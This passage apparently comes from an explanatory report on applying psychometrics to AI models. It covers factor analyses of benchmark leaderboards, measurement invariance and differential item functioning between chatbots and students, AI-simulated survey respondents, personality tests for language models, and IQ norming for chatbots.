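A third explanation is that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. A child with a good memory learns words faster, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow explanations, and better reasoning helps the child learn more words. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that abilities that start out unrelated can become positively correlated in this way.

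All three explanations can produce the same table of correlations, so factor analysis can't distinguish between them. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether children whose vocabulary improves go on to make faster progress in reasoning. Each explanation has a counterpart in AI. Larger models may be better at everything, different benchmarks may require some of the same skills (such as following a long question), and learning to write code may help a model reason about other subjects.

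### The first factor studies of AI models

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits Ryan Burnell and colleagues with the first factor analysis of language models, published in 2023. They analyzed 29 models with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using scores from HELM, the large collection of benchmarks mentioned earlier. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

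Burnell's team used exploratory factor analysis and kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the largest share of the variation that the tasks had in common (33%) and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The names are debatable, since two tests of deductive reasoning loaded on comprehension instead of reasoning. The three-factor solution also fitted the data badly by the usual standards, which the team attributed to the small sample. Correlations from only 29 language models are too imprecise to settle how many factors there are. Even if the models were all independent, a correlation of 0.56 between two tasks would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.77.

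In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers used a clustering program to remove the most redundant ones. They then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. They sorted benchmark questions into 12 tests, three for each of four abilities in the CHC taxonomy: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73.

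Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above the four abilities, but that model failed because it estimated negative variances for two of the abilities, which is impossible. They then explored the data and settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor and one narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests. To make it fit, they also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons outside the factors. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, less than the 73% expected for equally correlated tests with a single factor, partly because the other parts of the model explain some of the correlations.

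The researchers chose this model after seeing the data and checked it on the same data, so its good fit is weak evidence that the structure is right. The positive correlations are much better established, and the results were similar with either 1,599 or 2,415 models.

Some of the correlations are hard to reconcile with the list of abilities. Questions on law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with questions on health. Yet two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same benchmark, one assigned to reasoning and the other to mathematical knowledge, correlated at only 0.35. Measurement error can't explain the low correlation, because the estimated reliabilities of the two sets would allow a correlation of up to 0.80.

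Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why 0.73 may be so high. The tests had little measurement error, with a median reliability of 0.97, and they were all verbal, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed. The wide range of ability among the models also matters. On the American history questions, which have four options, the average score was 65% with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the sample ranged from models that were probably guessing to models that got most questions right.

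A wide range of ability raises correlations for the same reason it raises reliability. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 because both depend on one ability. In a group where the standard deviation of that ability is half as large, and nothing else differs, the correlation is 0.40. So 0.73 describes this collection of models, and a leaderboard with fewer weak models would probably give a lower correlation.

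### Six structures and 4,287 models

Hardy and colleagues analysed answers to individual questions on a newer version of the same leaderboard. Its six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), expert-level questions (GPQA), mathematics, following instructions (IFEval) and two kinds of reasoning (BBH and MuSR). The sample was 4,287 models submitted up to March 2025. Fitting a statistical structure to more than 20,000 questions at once isn't practical, so the researchers repeatedly drew a few random questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to these questions, and combined the results of 400 rounds.

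They compared the structures on several measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations than a model that assumes there are none, and 0.95 or more usually counts as good. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the real and reproduced correlations, and should be at most 0.08. The researchers also used AUC to measure how well each structure predicted held-back answers. AUC is the chance that a structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

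| Structure | CFI | SRMR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The results rule out the idea that the benchmarks measure six unrelated abilities. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model because it predicts well and has the second-best fit. The more flexible version reproduces the correlations better but predicts poorly, which they take as a sign that it overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample.

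The predictions are less useful for choosing a structure than they appear. Six unrelated factors predict almost as well as the bifactor model, although they fit the correlations very poorly. The hierarchical model is a restricted form of six correlated factors, and the two fit the correlations equally well, yet one scores 0.89 on prediction and the other 0.55. This gap may come from how the software estimates each AI model's abilities rather than from the structure.

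The bifactor model is the most useful of the six, but that doesn't make it accurate. It misses the usual standards for CFI and SRMR. Hardy and colleagues reply that those standards come from much smaller studies, and that tiny faults can look serious in a sample of thousands. But their argument mainly concerns a third index, RMSEA, on which the model already passes. Its typical error in a correlation is 0.12, which is not tiny.

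Most of the benchmarks measured little beyond the general factor. On held-back data, the researchers estimated a reliability of 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval, 0.62 for the one specific to mathematics, and below 0.30 for those specific to the other four benchmarks. A developer who reports a gain on BBH as a gain in reasoning may mostly be reporting a general improvement in the model. The researchers also shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" contained a random mixture. This lowered the bifactor model's CFI by only about 0.05, so much of its good fit doesn't depend on which benchmark a question came from.

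Under every structure, some pairs of questions were more strongly related than the factors could explain. One possible reason is that some models handle a certain answer format badly, so they fail several otherwise unrelated questions together. Such dependence between items makes a test seem more precise than it is. IFEval and MuSR, by contrast, were less strongly related than the structures predicted.

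Training may explain this mismatch. Models set up to use a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, scored much higher on the IFEval factor and somewhat lower on the MuSR factor, though the MuSR effect was far less stable across sets of questions. These factors measure what remains after accounting for general ability, so a lower score on the MuSR factor means a model did worse on MuSR than its general ability would suggest. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when training improves one skill and weakens another.

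### Who submitted the model

Hardy and colleagues then used generalizability theory to split the variation in benchmark scores by source. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43%. The contributor, mainly the Hugging Face account that submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2%, and how it was tuned and deployed for 1.9%. Combinations of these and unexplained variation made up the rest. Benchmark difficulty doesn't affect how models rank on the same benchmark, and when it is excluded, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variation.

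The contributor's name stands for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the training data and the money spent. Contributors mattered more than architecture under every grouping the researchers tried, but the comparison is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (3% to 13% for contributors and 2% to 10% for architecture).

The researchers also measured how dependably scores rise with model size. For ordinary benchmark scores, they divided the square of the average slope by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes across benchmarks, contributors and other conditions, which gave 0.53. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their average, so an average "scaling law" does little to predict how extra size affects scores on a particular benchmark. A similar calculation for the general factor gave 0.97.

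The two figures measure different things, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison. The biggest source of instability in the first was that some benchmarks reward size more than others. The second tracks only the general factor, and the narrower factors absorb the differences between benchmarks, so those differences can't affect it in the same way. The 0.97 shows that the link between size and the general factor hardly changes when the researchers draw different questions.

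Ranking the models by the general factor, after adjusting for these influences, kept the leaderboard's broad order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% did. This shows that the very top of the leaderboard depends heavily on how the scores are combined, though it doesn't prove that the new order is right.

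### Separating size from ability

Kearns suspects that the general factor in these studies mostly reflects model size. Unlike a person's general ability, the size of an open model can be looked up, because developers publish the number of parameters. If the factor mostly tracks that number, calling it "general ability" adds little.

He tested this on 4,395 models from the newer leaderboard, using 19 BBH tasks that range from detecting sarcasm to identifying the shape a piece of drawing code produces. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted. So size explains some of the correlation, but models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do so on others.

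The correlations that remain after controlling for parameter count may still reflect scale rather than ability, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. Ilić and Gignac point out that extra parameters help less without extra training data. Controlling for the amount of training data as well would be a stricter test.

Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which has two layers:

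capability = *w* × log(size) + the model's own deviation

adjusted score = loadings × capabilities + error specific to the task

The first layer comes from research on scaling laws, which use a model's size to predict its performance. The second is ordinary factor analysis. The adjustment allows for guessing and uses the S-shaped curve of item response theory, because scores can't keep rising in a straight line as they approach 100%. The weight *w* shows how much each capability improves with size, but two models of the same size can still differ.

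In an ordinary factor analysis of the unadjusted scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, no single factor dominated, and the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. A version that adjusted the scores but ignored size gave almost the same figures, 41% and 37%. The adjustment for the shape of the curve, not the separation of size from ability, must therefore have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size to the model improved two measures that penalize complexity but slightly worsened the others.

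A good model of capabilities should also predict performance on new tasks. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of AI models that did worst on the omitted task to learn how scores on it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the best 20%. This is hard because the predictions have to go beyond the range of the scores used to make them. He compared his method with one that uses principal components and one that uses only the AI models' size.

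| Method | Average squared error | Tasks with a lower error than the principal-components method |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 12 of 19 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | – |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 0 of 19 |

Size alone did much worse than either of the other methods, so the capabilities contain useful information that the number of parameters doesn't. The difference between the first two methods is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637) and depends heavily on one task, which is about the order of events in time. Without that task, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns's approach is a reasonable way to include size, but this test doesn't show that it predicts better than principal components.

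Whether to remove the effect of size at all is also debatable. If larger models are better at many things because they are larger, then size is a cause of general ability, and a factor that follows size reflects something real. Psychologists face a similar choice with children's ages. In a group aged 4 to 18, nearly every ability correlates strongly with the others because older children do better at nearly everything. Test makers compare children of the same age because they want to measure differences that don't come from growing up. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether skills depend on one another has reason to remove the effect of size, but someone choosing a model for a job does not.

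### From a general factor to general intelligence

A general factor doesn't show that any model is highly capable, since adding ten points to every score would leave the correlations unchanged. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor was very strong even though the average score on a set of school mathematics problems was 18%. Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or only the result of learning a lot.

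Family relationships between models can produce a general factor too. Suppose half the models in a sample descend from one base model and half from another. Within each family, scores on different tests are uncorrelated. But the first base model had better training data, so its descendants average two within-family standard deviations higher on every test. Across the whole sample, every pair of tests then correlates at 0.5, about the same as in people, solely because of one difference between the two base models.

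Removing models with similar names only partly deals with this, because two developers can start from the same base model and choose unrelated names. Hardy and colleagues allow for differences between contributors, which helps, but many contributors start from the same few base models. A better check would be to calculate the correlations within each family, and between families using each family's average.

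The same applies to size. If two tests were correlated only because both depended on size, they would be uncorrelated among models of equal size, and a general factor based on such correlations would vanish. In Kearns's data, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the general factor would shrink but not disappear. All of these studies except Burnell's used openly available models from Hugging Face's leaderboards. Hugging Face stopped accepting submissions to the newer leaderboard in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and independent work that newer systems could do. Leading systems since then may differ from one another in other ways.

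Most importantly, correlations across models don't show how abilities are organized within one model. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good brakes, because manufacturers put both into expensive cars. A factor analysis of cars would find a general factor of performance, but tuning a car's engine wouldn't make it stop faster. Similarly, a well-funded AI developer may buy good data for both mathematics and law, and its models will do well in both subjects even if the two skills are entirely separate inside the model.

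Researchers have to change a model to find out whether its mathematical and legal abilities are separate. They could train it only on mathematics and see whether its answers to legal questions improve, or disable the parts it uses for mathematics and see what else gets worse. Such experiments could distinguish a shared ability from two skills that developers happen to improve together.

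## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and in AI systems

Suppose a model and a student both score 80% on a chemistry test. We can conclude that they know about the same amount of chemistry only if the test works the same way for both. The student may have lost marks on long calculations and the model on reading diagrams, in which case they would do very differently on another chemistry test. Psychologists faced this problem when they compared people who had taken a test in different languages or at different ages, and they developed ways to check for it.

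### Three levels of invariance

A test has measurement invariance if examinees of equal ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. The psychometrician William Meredith gave this definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to AI systems. To check for invariance, researchers usually fit the same factor model to both groups. For each subtest, the model has an equation:

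score = *α* + *λ* × ability + error

The loading *λ* is how many points one extra unit of ability adds to the expected score. The intercept *α* is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero. Analysts usually set zero at the average ability of one group.

Researchers first let all these numbers differ between the groups. They then require more of them to be equal at each step and check whether the model fits clearly worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI-generated survey answers, lists the usual three steps.

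| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests depend on which factors | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the ability relates to other things, such as school grades |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average abilities |

Suppose a memory subtest has an intercept of 10 in two countries, but a loading of 4 in the first and 2 in the second. If one person from each country has a memory ability two units above zero, the first will score 18 and the second 14. If the loadings are both 4 but the second country's intercept is 8, everyone there scores two points lower than an equally able person in the first country. Score differences within each country still mean the same thing, but the gap between the countries' averages is misleading.

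The language of a test can easily affect scores even when the ability being tested is the same. Bilingual Welsh speakers remember fewer digits in Welsh than in English, apparently because the Welsh words take longer to say. An examiner who compared Welsh and English scores directly would wrongly conclude that Welsh speakers have worse memories. A test can also measure different things in people of different ages. An arithmetic problem about writing cheques tests arithmetic in older adults, but in younger adults it also tests whether they know how a cheque works.

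When invariance fails, the statistics don't show why. The test may be flawed, or the groups may differ in the attribute itself.

### Finding the items responsible

A test can lack invariance because of only a few items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if examinees of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a wordy mathematics problem may disadvantage people who are good at mathematics but working in a second language. DIF methods compare people with similar scores on the rest of the test, because a difference in the groups' overall success on an item might only reflect a difference in mathematical ability.

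The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts examinees into bands by that score. Suppose two groups take the wordy problem:

| Score on the other items | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 right, 50 wrong | 40 right, 80 wrong |
| High | 160 right, 40 wrong | 40 right, 20 wrong |

Overall, 70% of first-language speakers and 44% of second-language speakers get the item right. Part of that gap exists because more of the second-language speakers are in the low band. Within the low band, the odds of a right answer are 50 to 50 for one group and 40 to 80 for the other, which is a ratio of 2. In the high band they are 160 to 40 and 40 to 20, again a ratio of 2. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

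*α*ₘₕ = Σ(*AD*/*N*) / Σ(*BC*/*N*)

In each band, *A* and *B* are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the first group, *C* and *D* are the same for the second group, and *N* is the total. Here the result is 2. Educational Testing Service treats a ratio below 1.5 as negligible and one of 2 or more as large. (A ratio of ½ is as large as a ratio of 2, but in the other direction.)

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss an item that favours one group among weak examinees and the other group among strong ones, because the two effects cancel out. Logistic regression can detect these cases. It models the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

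log odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*RG*

*R* is the score on the other items, and *G* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If *β*₂ differs from zero and *β*₃ doesn't, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability, much like a difference in intercepts. If *β*₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with ability, much like a difference in loadings.

Both methods depend on the rest of the test being a fair measure of ability. Like checks for drift in item difficulty, they can't detect a change that makes every item easier by the same amount, which might happen if an AI model had seen the whole test in training.

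### Six chatbots take a chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel treated chatbots and students as two groups of examinees. They used two multiple-choice tests that include diagrams and formulas. One was a set of 22 chemistry questions that 931 students had answered while preparing for their school-leaving exam. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 people.

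The six chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. In each of 20 separate sessions per chatbot, the researchers provided the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They pooled the 120 sets of answers, aimed for ten students per chatbot run, and removed students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range.

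Students averaged 71% on the chemistry questions and the chatbots averaged 76%, but the two groups had very different results on individual questions. The table shows the eight questions that the team's experts discussed.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Interpreting diagrams or labels that represent particles in solution |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | The same |
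| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Working from the volume of a gas to a mass |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Seeing that gas volumes are proportional to amounts |
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Knowing that table salt consists of ions |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Working out which substance gains electrons |

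Nine in ten students solved item 6, but chatbots solved it in fewer than half of their runs. On item 16, chatbots succeeded in nine in ten runs, while fewer than half of the students solved it. A teacher who built a test from questions like item 6 would conclude that students know more chemistry than chatbots, and one who used questions like item 16 would conclude the opposite.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 exam items. Logistic regression, for which the researchers also required a minimum effect size, flagged ten items on each test. The chatbots had the advantage on four of these chemistry items and six of these exam items. Neither method flagged chemistry item 20, which 55% of students and every chatbot run got right. Odds ratios are hard to estimate when one group never fails, so these methods may miss some of the most extreme differences.

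Zeinfeld and colleagues' list of Mantel-Haenszel results gives the opposite direction from logistic regression for all 20 items that both methods flagged. On the chemistry items, the raw scores agree with logistic regression, so the labels in the list are probably reversed. This undermines their claim that chatbots scored lower than students overall on items 6 and 7 but did better than students of equal ability, because the claim relies on those labels.

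The researchers ran a placebo test to see how often the methods raise false alarms. Fifty times for each test, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of the runs. People who did well on the other items were hardly more likely to get these three right, with correlations of 0.11 or less. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20, which rules out item 5.

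The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged exam items in 67 of Zeinfeld and colleagues' 2,000 placebo checks, or about 3%, which is within the 5% its significance level allows. Zeinfeld and colleagues consider the method too noisy to use alone, but this result is weak evidence that the additional items it flagged are false alarms. Many of them could reflect real but smaller differences.

A more serious problem is that 120 runs of six chatbots are not 120 independent examinees. If any two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.8 on an item, the 120 runs provide only as much information about chatbots in general as about seven independent runs would, since 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7. The 48% success rate on item 6 could come from three chatbots that always solve it and three that always fail. The placebo test can't detect this because it used 60 different people. A fairer test would pick six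 students and copy each one's answers 20 times with small changes. Many items would probably show DIF, because any six students have their own strengths and weaknesses.

Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the flagged items, working separately before agreeing on a joint account. In their view, chatbots apply formal rules well and avoid some common student mistakes, such as thinking that salt consists of atoms. They thought chatbots were weaker at interpreting diagrams, noticing what the wording implies, and carrying out long calculations.

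The diagram explanation is plausible, and it fits the errors in reading images that dominated the results of Humanity's First Exam. The long-calculation explanation is weaker, because item 16 also needs several steps and the chatbots did very well on it. The experts also knew beforehand which group each item favoured, and didn't examine any unflagged items for comparison. A better test would be to write new questions that differ only in whether they include a diagram, and predict the results in advance.

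### Whether hard questions are hard for both

Someone who uses human difficulty ratings to describe a model's ability assumes that questions hard for people are also hard for models. This assumption fails in the Weizmann chemistry data, where the share of students who answered an item correctly was practically unrelated to the share of chatbot runs that did (the correlation across the 22 items was −0.07). With so few items, the correlation in similar questions could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but even 0.4 is too low for student results to be a good guide to which questions are hard for chatbots.

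Difficulty looks more similar for people and models across broad subject areas. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, gave ten models 358 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. They scored the models using the difficulty, discrimination and guessing values that the Brazilian authorities had estimated from human candidates. Mathematics was the hardest area for both people and models, and human sciences were easier. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 84% of the mathematics questions and all of the human sciences questions.

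Results can agree on a few broad areas and still differ widely on individual questions. Applying the human item values to models also assumes that those values hold for models, so the scores can't show that they do. Taschetto and Fileto mention earlier work on the Chinese entrance exam in which even the best models made unexpected mistakes on easy questions.

In *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), Gor, Daumé and colleagues looked for the kinds of question on which people and AI systems differ most. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game whose questions typically have five clues, starting with the hardest and ending with a giveaway. They turned each question into several test items, the first containing only the first clue, the second containing the first two, and so on, for a total of 3,042 items. The test-takers were 155 experienced players and about 70 AI systems, including language models,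 programs that search Wikipedia, and combinations of the two.

Most players had tried only a few dozen questions, so the researchers built 20 human "agents". Five were individuals, and the rest were groups of 5, 10 or 15 players of similar skill. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the researchers used the majority answer.

Their model, called CAIMIRA, extends item response theory to five skills. Each question has a difficulty *d* on each skill and a weight *r* for how much that skill matters, with the weights adding up to 1. For an examinee with skills *s*, the chance of a right answer depends on the weighted sum of the gaps:

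*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *r*(*s* − *d*)))

The program learns to predict the weights and difficulties from the text of each question and its answer, so it can also estimate them for questions that nobody has tried. The researchers named the five skills afterwards, by checking which features of a question were associated with each skill.

People did best with indirect clues, such as a description of a fictional character that used no names. Larger language models often beat people on history questions that connected specific people, places and events. Both did well on science. Search programs did better than most language models on questions that had complicated sentences but a close match in Wikipedia.

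CAIMIRA gives each question the same difficulties for people and AI systems, so it can only explain differences between them as differences in skill. It is useful for describing where they diverge, but it doesn't test measurement invariance. The human players were enthusiasts, and a majority vote among 15 people is not a typical person's answer. The AI systems date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have caught up with people on indirect clues. Gor and colleagues also warn that the questions have been public since 2011, so some models may have seen the answers.

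### AI systems as stand-ins for human examinees

Piloting items on people is slow and expensive, so test makers would like to use AI models as examinees instead. This works only if the models' answers relate to the items the same way people's answers do.

In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) tested the idea with 14 questions about using computers and mobile devices. Respondents rated whether they could do something without help, such as sending a file, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The human answers came from 6,245 adults in a Korean national survey. Song and Hong then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 imaginary Koreans whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

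The AI answers had an internal consistency of about 0.94, which would normally be considered good for a test. But on the computer questions, people chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers, while the AI model chose it in only 0.2%. Among people aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86% chose the lowest category on all seven computer questions, but none of the imaginary people did.

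A test maker who relied on the AI answers would have merged the lowest category with the next one up, because the lowest would have looked redundant. In the human data, that merger puts 26% of respondents at the bottom of the computer scale, where the test can't tell them apart. The test maker would also have concluded that the scale needed only harder questions, although many people couldn't do any of the seven tasks. Song and Hong tried changing the instructions, reversing the order of the categories, and giving the model details of each person's access to technology. None of these changes produced the missing low scores.

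The study covers one model and self-reported skills, which may differ from actual ones. But research on questions with right answers has found related problems. According to Song and Hong, Liu and colleagues found that AI answers to algebra questions covered a narrower range of ability than people's. Säuberli and colleagues tried 18 models as pilot participants for multiple-choice questions and found that the models were overconfident.

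AI answers to different survey items are also too consistent with one another. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median correlation between items was 0.36 for language models and 0.22 for people. A high reliability coefficient from simulated examinees may therefore mean only that the model gives them more consistent personality or skill profiles than real people have.

### How the answers come about

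A language model can write out its reasoning, much as people think aloud for a psychologist, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers therefore often change something that shouldn't affect the answers and see whether they change.

Sühr and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. Someone who solves a problem by following a rule should do equally well whether the answer is common or rare. This suggests the models were partly relying on what text usually looks like, although models trained since then to reason at length may rely on this less.

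Wrong answers are informative too, because test makers often design the wrong options to match common misconceptions. Zeinfeld and colleagues report that the chatbots avoided several of these misconceptions in chemistry, but they also cite a study that found a moderate match between the mistakes of language models and those of students. Where the mistakes differ, a score that a teacher can use to decide what a student needs to learn next may not be useful for identifying what a model lacks.

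Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. In the predictions, the questionnaires correlated in the same pattern as in people, but more strongly. In the larger models trained to follow instructions, internal activity also reflected these correlations. The models had learned which human traits tend to go together, which is different from having the traits.

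Measurement invariance fails most clearly on personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models often agree with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". In *Personality Without Persons?*, the usual five personality dimensions did not appear in the models' answers. Four of the five were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Some items make little sense for a chatbot, such as "I like to go to parties", an example given in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). All these findings concern how models describe themselves, so they can't show that a reasoning or chemistry test fails in the same way.

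### The case against giving human tests to AI

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop interpreting AI systems' scores on human tests as measures of human traits, and to develop tests designed for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its scores get their meaning from a statistical model that researchers fitted to the answers of a particular population.
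2. AI systems don't belong to that population, so the model may not fit them.
3. The attribute itself may not exist in an AI system, or may take a different form, because psychologists defined it by studying people, who have bodies and social lives.
4. Similar scores don't prove that people and AI systems share the attribute, because something else can produce them.
5. Researchers therefore need to establish measurement invariance before they interpret an AI system's score as a measure of the human attribute.

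Psychologists already accept that a test may not measure the same thing in different groups of people. They wouldn't use the SAT, a university admissions test, to assess small children. This gives researchers a reason to check whether a human test is valid for AI systems, but it doesn't show that the test is invalid for them.

The argument about similar scores is much stronger for personality than for ability. On a five-point personality scale, the human average is usually near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every question also ends up near the middle, because agreeing counts towards the trait on some items and against it on others. On a four-option reasoning test, a model that did this would score about 25%. Giving the same answer every time therefore can't explain a score of 90% on unseen reasoning questions, though a model with that score still may not have reasoned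 as a person would.

One reply to the argument is that a model that correctly converts gas volumes to masses in 95 of 100 new problems can solve such problems, whatever chemistry ability means for a machine. Sühr and colleagues accept that we can learn useful things about what models can do by comparing them with people on human tests. They object to the further claim that the score measures a human trait.

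The reply is correct about the tasks in the test, but people who use it usually want to draw conclusions about other tasks too. Evidence that a test supports such conclusions for people doesn't show that it supports them for a model. The same is true of using two tests to stand for fluid reasoning.

A second reply is that researchers can test for invariance item by item instead of rejecting a whole test. If most items work the same way for people and models, researchers can compare the two on those items and set the others aside. Psychologists do this when a few items in a translated test work differently from the originals. The Weizmann results show how hard this may be with AI. If 29 of the 40 exam items work differently for students and chatbots, only 11 are left to compare, and the total score used to match the two groups isn't a neutral measure of ability either. If only the ten items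 flagged by logistic regression work differently, the approach looks far more practical.

Both sides also have to decide which AI systems belong in the comparison group. Loadings depend on how the members of a group differ. A collection of old and new models may give different loadings from a collection of this year's best, so a test may pass an invariance check with one collection and fail with the other. The invariance check isn't defined for a single model, so researchers can only ask whether the model's pattern of right and wrong answers would be plausible for a person with the same score. The pattern is implausible if the model solves the hardest questions but misses easy ones.

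Tests designed for AI would have the same problem, because models differ from one another too. Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to check for invariance between models as well, and they list four open problems to solve before researchers can design AI tests on sound principles. Until then, evaluators who abandoned human tests would lose the comparison with people and still have no guarantee that the new scores meant the same thing for any two models.

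## Putting scores on a scale

The man who solved 19 of 26 picture puzzles still has only a count. A psychologist can interpret it by comparing him with other people, which makes the score norm-referenced, or by describing the kinds of task he can do, which makes it criterion-referenced. A runner gets the first kind of result when she learns that she beat 90% of the field, and the second when she learns that she covered ten kilometres in 45 minutes. AI evaluators have borrowed both approaches, and several of the best-known numbers about AI progress depend on them.

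### How a count becomes an IQ

To calculate an IQ, a psychologist subtracts the norm group's average from the person's raw score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations above average:

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Suppose people in their twenties solve 15 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A 25-year-old who solves 19 has a *z* of 1 and an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of people that age. If people in their seventies average 11 puzzles with the same standard deviation, a 75-year-old who solves 19 has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98%. Raw scores often don't follow a bell curve, so publishers usually convert each person's percentile rank to the *z* with that rank on a bell curve.

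What a score means therefore depends on the norm group. Publishers match this group to the population, as the makers of the WJ V did, because norms based on volunteers would be misleading. People who seek out puzzles for fun are probably better at them than most, so an average person compared with them would get a low score.

Norms also go out of date. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' performance on IQ tests had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or roughly three points a decade. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries, and the pattern became known as the Flynn effect. Someone who scores 100 on norms that are 20 years old might score only 94 on new ones with the same answers. Explanations include longer schooling, better nutrition and more practice with abstract problems. In some countries, including Norway, the gains later stopped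 or reversed, so publishers have to test a new sample rather than subtract three points a decade.

Very high scores are based on the least data. An IQ of 145 corresponds to a *z* of 3, which about one person in 740 reaches if the scores follow a bell curve. A norm group of 2,000 therefore contains about three such people, spread over all ages, and an age group of 200 has about a one-in-four chance of containing even one. Publishers fill in the top of the table by assuming that the curve keeps its shape where they have hardly any data, so the difference between 145 and 150 depends mostly on that assumption.

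### An IQ for a chatbot

The website TrackingAI gives AI models a public test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image-reading version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first in April 2026 with a score of 145. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 141, and the best model from the French company Mistral scored 97.

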